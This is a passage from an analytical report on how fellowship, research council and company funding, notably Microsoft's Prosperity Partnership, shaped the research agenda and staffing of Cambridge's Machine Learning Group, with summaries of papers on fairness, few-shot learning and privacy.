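If the fellowship steered Weller's research, the subjects in its plan should appear in his later hiring and publications. They do appear in an undated advertisement for research posts in the Machine Learning Group, in which Weller sought people to work on "Fairness, Interpretability or Robustness" with partners in fields including healthcare and criminal justice. He also wanted to improve the performance of teams of people and machines, which was part of the Leverhulme project but not of the published fellowship plan.

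| Subject | Leverhulme project | Fellowship plan | Job advertisement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Yes, as transparency | Yes | Yes |
| Robustness | Yes, as reliability | Yes | Yes |
| Fairness | No | Yes | Yes |
| Healthcare | No | Yes | Yes |
| Criminal justice | No | Yes | Yes |
| People and machines working together | Yes | No | Yes |

The healthcare work went ahead. In a notice for a talk, the University of Cambridge (2023) described research by Pingfan Song, a senior research associate in the Department of Engineering, on fairness, interpretability and robustness in settings such as medical imaging. The university attributed the Turing AI Fellowship that supported this research to Song. But Song is not on the government's list of fellows, and the research aims closely match Weller's, so Song was almost certainly working on Weller's award.

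Weller's papers follow the plan less closely. *Explainable Machine Learning in Deployment*, which he wrote with Bhatt and eight others, came out in January 2020, ten months before UKRI announced the fellowship. The researchers interviewed people about how their organisations used methods for explaining a model's decisions. Some of these methods score how much each piece of information, such as an applicant's income, affected the result. Others look for a small change that would have reversed the result. Most of the organisations that used such methods did so to help their own engineers debug models, rather than the people affected by the decisions.

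Weller had distinguished these two needs in 2018, and the study gave him and Bhatt evidence that the second was not being met. Bhatt cited the study in a later talk, *Trustworthy Machine Learning*, when introducing his own research on transparency and on how people work with AI.

Weller also worked on fairness soon after the award. The Leverhulme Centre for the Future of Intelligence lists a 2021 paper by Weller, Michiel Bakker and others, *Beyond Reasonable Doubt*. Its main example is lending. A bank that uses the same amount of information about everyone will make more mistakes about people with short credit histories. The researchers proposed that the bank keep gathering information about each applicant until it reaches a set level of confidence.

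If the level is 90 per cent, the bank's first check might reach it for an applicant with a long record but leave the bank only 70 per cent sure about a newcomer. If the bank decided then, its chance of error would be 30 per cent for the newcomer, three times as high as for the other applicant. The bank should therefore spend more of its budget on the newcomer's case. The paper came out so soon after the fellowship began that Weller may well have started the work beforehand.

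Two later papers name the fellowship in their funding statements. *Getting aligned on representational alignment* (2023) surveys how researchers in neuroscience, cognitive science and machine learning compare the ways people, animals and machines represent the world. For example, most people would say a dog is more like a wolf than like a mop, but a neural network might put a shaggy dog closer to the mop, even if it labels pictures of all three correctly. Researchers can have people and networks compare the same objects, then measure how well their comparisons agree. The survey proposed a common framework because the three fields had been asking similar questions in different terms.

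*Building Machines that Learn and Think with People* (2024) is also a broad discussion rather than a report of one experiment. Weller and his co-authors wanted AI systems to be "thought partners" that model the people they work with, including their goals and limitations. They favoured a Bayesian approach, in which the system updates its estimate of what someone knows or wants as that person speaks or acts. This approach is closer to the Leverhulme project's interest in theory of mind than to the fellowship plan. Neither paper is mainly about healthcare or criminal justice.

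In both papers Weller credited the fellowship, the Alan Turing Institute and the Leverhulme Trust together, so the statements do not show what each one paid for. His co-authors had other funders, and the 2024 paper lists fourteen sources of support, including Microsoft Research, the US Office of Naval Research and an Open Philanthropy fellowship.

Weller also worked on subjects outside the plan. In 2024 he and 18 co-authors published *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, which examines how governments could regulate AI through the chips and data centres it needs. It argues that computing hardware is easier to monitor than data or algorithms, partly because few companies make the most advanced chips. It also warns that badly designed controls could threaten privacy and concentrate power.

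UKRI arguably selected Weller for research he was already doing, and there is little sign that the fellowship changed his technical interests. By 2018 he was working on explanations, bias and performance outside the laboratory, which correspond to the plan's three technical subjects. The Leverhulme project also covered two of them.

The objection is weaker for the areas where he applied the research. UKRI wanted fellows to work with partners outside universities, which gave applicants a reason to name practical settings, and Song's work on medical imaging fits the plan closely. Still, Weller may have picked healthcare because it interested him. Criminal justice features less in the research, since none of these papers is mainly about courts or policing.

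The fellowship probably made more difference by paying for researchers. If a researcher costs £80,000 a year including overheads, two posts for five years would take £800,000 of an average award and leave about £500,000 for Weller's own time and other costs. Weller already had support from the Turing and the Leverhulme centre, so he could have continued his work without the fellowship, but he might not have been able to hire someone like Song to work on medical images.

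## Research council and company money for the wider group

The Machine Learning Group had to agree a plan with Microsoft for their Prosperity Partnership, Machine Learning for Tomorrow, whereas Adrian Weller drew up his own fellowship plan. The University of Cambridge announced the five-year project on 18 October 2019, and UKRI dates its start to 2020.

The plan was to fix four faults in machine learning systems. They need too much data, which is a problem in medicine, where datasets are often small and noisy. They are inflexible, since each one learns a single task that never changes. They are brittle, and can fail badly when data are noisy or missing, or when someone has chosen the input to fool them. This is the fault closest to safety. Finally, they are only partly automated, because an expert still has to design and tune them. The partners planned to test their methods in health, enterprise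 tools and games development, and Microsoft sells products in the last two.

### What the partnership cost

Microsoft described the project as "multi-million-pound" and said the company would receive none of the government's money, but gave no exact figure. As a rough guide, *Evaluation of the Prosperity Partnerships programme* (Vingre, Knee and colleagues, 2023) puts the average partnership in the third funding round at about £6.7 million from all sources. The Cambridge project's date suggests that it belonged to that round.

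Companies must pay half the cost of a Prosperity Partnership in cash. According to Technopolis' *Evaluation of the EPSRC Prosperity Partnerships Programme* (2023), companies supplied £167 million of the programme's first £337 million, public funders £130 million and universities £40 million. If Microsoft and Cambridge's partnership was of average size for the third round and divided its costs in the same way, Microsoft would have paid about £3.3 million, public funders £2.6 million and Cambridge £0.8 million.

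The Cambridge project's budget may have been smaller than average. Its plan included training at least three doctoral students, one research associate and two senior research associates. At £100,000 for each doctorate and £80,000 a year for each of the others, they would cost £1.5 million over five years. The rest of an average budget would have had to cover professors' time, computers or extra staff.

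Microsoft was already funding doctoral students, postdoctoral researchers and interns at Cambridge through a wider initiative. It launched that initiative in October 2018 to tackle the "brain drain" from universities, according to the University of Cambridge's *Multi-million pound initiative from Microsoft to support AI research at Cambridge*. Microsoft presents the partnership as part of the same effort, so adding the two together could count some of the money twice.

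### Learning from a few examples

Much of the partnership's research was on few-shot learning, in which a system learns to recognise something new from a handful of examples. One use is an app that a blind person can teach to find their own keys or wallet. *ORBIT* (Massiceti, Zintgraf and colleagues, 2021) introduced a dataset for developing such apps. For the dataset, 77 blind and low-vision people recorded 3,822 videos of 486 objects on their phones. Some videos show an object alone and others among clutter. Many images are blurred or badly framed, unlike the tidy pictures in most earlier datasets.

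The researchers trained systems on videos from 44 users and tested them on 17 others. Each system learned a test user's objects from that person's videos, then tried to identify them in new ones. Results varied widely between users. For some, one method identified the object correctly in only about a quarter of the frames from cluttered scenes. Looking at users individually reveals failures that an average score would hide, so ORBIT is useful for research on robustness as well as for building an app.

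UKRI lists ORBIT among the partnership's results, but Microsoft's AI for Accessibility programme paid for the dataset. The partnership supported just one of the nine authors, John Bronskill of Cambridge.

The partnership had a larger part in LITE, a training method that saves computer memory. Bronskill, Massiceti and colleagues developed it in *Memory Efficient Meta-Learning with Large Images* (2021) for meta-learning, where a system practises on many small tasks so that it can learn a new one quickly. A single task can include 1,000 example images, and the system normally has to keep its calculations for all of them in memory until it has worked out how to adjust itself. Memory use rises with the square of an image's width, so images 224 pixels wide need about seven times as much memory as images 84 pixels wide.

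LITE still runs every image through the system, but works out the adjustment from a random few. Suppose a task has N images, image n contributes eₙ to a total e, and L is the system's error. The exact gradient, which shows how to change the system's settings φ to reduce the error, is

dL/dφ = L′(e) × Σ deₙ/dφ,

where the sum runs over all N images. LITE calculates L′(e) from every image, but adds up the second part for only H of them and multiplies the result by N/H. If four images contributed 1, 2, 3 and 6 to the sum, the true total would be 12. Choosing one at random and multiplying by four gives 4, 8, 12 or 24, which average 12. Each estimate is noisy, but the errors cancel out over many training steps.

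On ORBIT's cluttered videos, LITE and larger images raised the share of frames that one meta-learning method identified correctly from 50.3 to 61.4 per cent. With a better image-processing network, the method reached 66.3 per cent and took 1.7 seconds to learn a user's objects. Retraining the last layer of the same network took 140 seconds and scored 63.1 per cent.

In a test with small images on another benchmark, LITE's shortcut lowered the score from 68.4 per cent, with the exact calculation, to 63.6 per cent. But it made larger images practical, and these raised the score to 73.9 per cent.

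Training one LITE system took about 20 hours on a single GPU, whereas a rival method needed eight GPUs for a week. Needing less computing power is a big advantage for a university lab, particularly because Cambridge students were short of GPUs in 2021.

LITE is a general tool rather than a safety method. Bronskill and colleagues warned that few-shot recognition could have military and surveillance uses, and that researchers had not yet thoroughly studied whether meta-learning systems estimate their uncertainty accurately. UKRI reports that the team's recognition methods are being added to Seeing AI, Microsoft's app for blind and low-vision people.

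### Privacy and clinical trials

An app that learns from videos of someone's home should not reveal what was in them. Differential privacy limits how much any one training example can affect the trained model. In its simplest form, adding or removing an example can multiply the probability of any outcome by at most e^ε. A smaller ε means stronger privacy, and at ε = 1 the limit is a factor of about 2.7. Developers usually achieve this by capping each example's influence and adding random noise, but the noise can obscure what a system learns from only a few pictures.

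Tobaben, Shysheya and Bronskill (2023) measured this problem in *On the Efficacy of Differentially Private Few-shot Image Classification*, a collaboration between Cambridge and the University of Helsinki. They found that a private system needed more images of each class to match a non-private one, and that the number rose as the privacy guarantee became stricter. An app designer therefore has to ask users for more pictures, accept weaker privacy, or accept lower accuracy.

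The work on clinical trials bears most directly on safety. In an adaptive trial, an automated system uses the results so far to decide which treatment the next patient gets. Members of the partnership worked with Weller and two other specialists, Niki Kilbertus and Sofía Villar, on a review of how such trials can be unfair. UKRI also lists a 2024 paper by Isabel Chien on safe exploration in dose-finding trials. Safe exploration means learning which doses work without exposing patients to too much risk.

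Chien's paper concerns trials in which participants differ, where averages can mislead. Suppose a trial permits any dose that harms no more than 20 per cent of participants, and four-fifths of the participants are in group A and the rest in group B. A dose that harms 10 per cent of group A and 40 per cent of group B harms 16 per cent of participants overall, so it is permitted, although it harms group B at twice the permitted rate.

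Other results were closer to products. Members of the team helped run a competition to predict pupils' answers to maths questions, which led to a project with the company Pinpoint Learning. They also worked with Hawk-Eye, which makes refereeing technology, and the developer of the game Football Manager to apply their methods to football.

### The awards that followed

UKRI's record of the partnership lists several later awards, from companies as well as public funders.

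| Funder | Sum | Period | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toyota | £150,000 | March 2020 to March 2022 | Research grant |
| Arm | £50,000 | From January 2021 | Unrestricted gift |
| Arm | £25,000 | From January 2022 | Unrestricted gift |
| Toyota | £382,709 | February 2023 to January 2025 | Learning new categories over time |
| EPSRC | £8,576,838 | February 2024 to January 2029 | ProbAI hub, shared by a consortium |
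| Alan Turing Institute | £65,000 | May 2024 to March 2025 | Computing for weather forecasting |
| European Commission | £20,000,000 | June 2025 to June 2030 | A project called DVPS |

According to UKRI's record, the partnership's publications led directly to the work with Toyota, which wants self-driving cars that keep learning. That is plausible for the second grant, but the first began in March 2020, before the ORBIT and LITE papers came out, so the group's earlier research probably led to it.

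The gifts from Arm, a chip designer, came with the fewest conditions but were small. Together they would not cover one doctorate at £100,000.

The Alan Turing Institute's award is good evidence that funding added capacity. It paid for the computing that took Aardvark Weather, an AI forecasting system, from a proof of concept to research that *Nature* accepted. The institute's help is described as vital in UKRI's record. However, Aardvark is not a safety project, and Microsoft and EPSRC also helped fund it.

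ProbAI studies the mathematical and computational foundations of probabilistic AI, which could help systems estimate their own uncertainty. Its £8.58 million comes to about £1.7 million a year for the whole consortium, and Cambridge gets only part of that. Turner received £1.2 million from a European bid. The bid was almost certainly for the European award, in which case his share would be only 6 per cent of the total. The money paid for a new group at the Alan Turing Institute, so it was not really Cambridge funding.

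Turner's funding now exceeds £40 million, according to the University of Cambridge's *Professor Richard E. Turner*. ProbAI and the European award make up £28.6 million of that if he counts both in full. An earlier University of Cambridge profile listed over £10 million from companies, including Google and Amazon, and over £15 million from EPSRC, so companies had supplied roughly two-fifths of the combined amount.

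### Google, two fellowships and a new lab

Google gave $750,000 to the Automatic Statistician, Zoubin Ghahramani's project to automate data analysis, years before the Microsoft partnership began working on the same problem. The system has some value for safety because it estimates its own uncertainty.

In 2021 Ghahramani won a Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellowship, which he would hold while working at Google. The University of Oxford's *Global leaders named as Turing AI World-Leading Researcher Fellows* lists £2.6 million from UKRI and £1.45 million from four companies, which included the chipmaker Graphcore and the self-driving car company Wayve but not Google. Ghahramani planned to build systems that adapt to new data and report when they cannot reach a correct conclusion. He had already called in 2017 for machines to tell people when they are unsure, so the second aim probably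 did not originate with the fellowship.

Hernández-Lobato planned to use his own fellowship in molecular design to train models that place atoms in three-dimensional space and suggest how chemists could make the result, according to the University of Cambridge. The work was intended for drugs, solar cells and batteries. The plan included robust models, but the fellowship was not a safety project.

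Cambridge will also share in SOFAIR, one of two AI labs that UKRI launched in June 2026 with up to £60 million. SOFAIR is to develop open-source AI that runs on widely available hardware. University College London leads it, with Cambridge, Oxford and Edinburgh as partners, according to WebWire's *UKRI launches two AI research labs to stay ahead in global race*. Each lab was to get about £8 million at first, and more if it passed an assessment in autumn 2026. An equal split of the first £8 million would give Cambridge about £2 million, but the lead university will probably take more than a quarter, and Cambridge's share need not go to the Machine Learning Group.

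### The pull towards products

Company money may draw academics towards whatever the company can sell, and the design of the Prosperity Partnerships gives some support to this worry. Technopolis found that companies liked the scheme because they could lead the research, and it reported a shift away from programmes driven mainly by academics. Each partnership has a lead investigator from the company, and 73 per cent of the companies surveyed expected to launch new products. However, these findings cover the whole scheme, and Microsoft may have been less demanding than most of the companies.

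The Cambridge plan describes the research as central to Microsoft's vision and suggests that one method could support AI hardware the company was developing. Applicants to the scheme were asked to describe benefits to business, so commercial claims like these are to be expected.

The results did not follow the plan closely. UKRI's record describes the main areas of work as object recognition, education, healthcare and drug discovery. None of these is an enterprise tool, and the main games project was with the makers of Football Manager rather than Microsoft. If Microsoft meant the list of applications to steer the research, it did not enforce the list strictly.

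The methods also predate the funding. In 2019, before the partnership began, Turner and Bronskill published one of the systems they later trained with LITE. The scheme required partners to build on an existing relationship, so it was bound to favour researchers whose work already interested the company.

Microsoft probably had more influence through its staff. The LITE paper has six authors, three of whom worked at Microsoft Research, and ORBIT has nine, four of whom worked there. Turner was a visiting researcher there for more than three years. Colleagues this close could agree on a topic informally, without a contract that specified it.

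In the partnership's defence, the team published its work openly, and other researchers have used it. For example, *Evaluating Multimodal Language Models as Visual Assistants for Visually Impaired Users* (2025) used 1,069 of ORBIT's video clips. Microsoft's rivals can benefit from open publication too, but it does not show who chose the research questions. A company could publish everything and still fund only research that suits its products.

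The work on fairness is a better example of research beyond Microsoft's commercial interests, because fairer clinical trials are not an obvious Microsoft product. The work on privacy is a weaker example, because the team has been working with Microsoft's Confidential Computing group on private learning, and a company whose apps learn from customers' photographs has commercial reasons to want it. The original plan promised "secure, private, interpretable and robust AI", but interpretability is not among the four main areas of results.

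The partnership's effect on the brain drain is also uncertain. The partnership paid for research posts at Cambridge, but Technopolis found that companies in the scheme often later hire the doctoral students they host.
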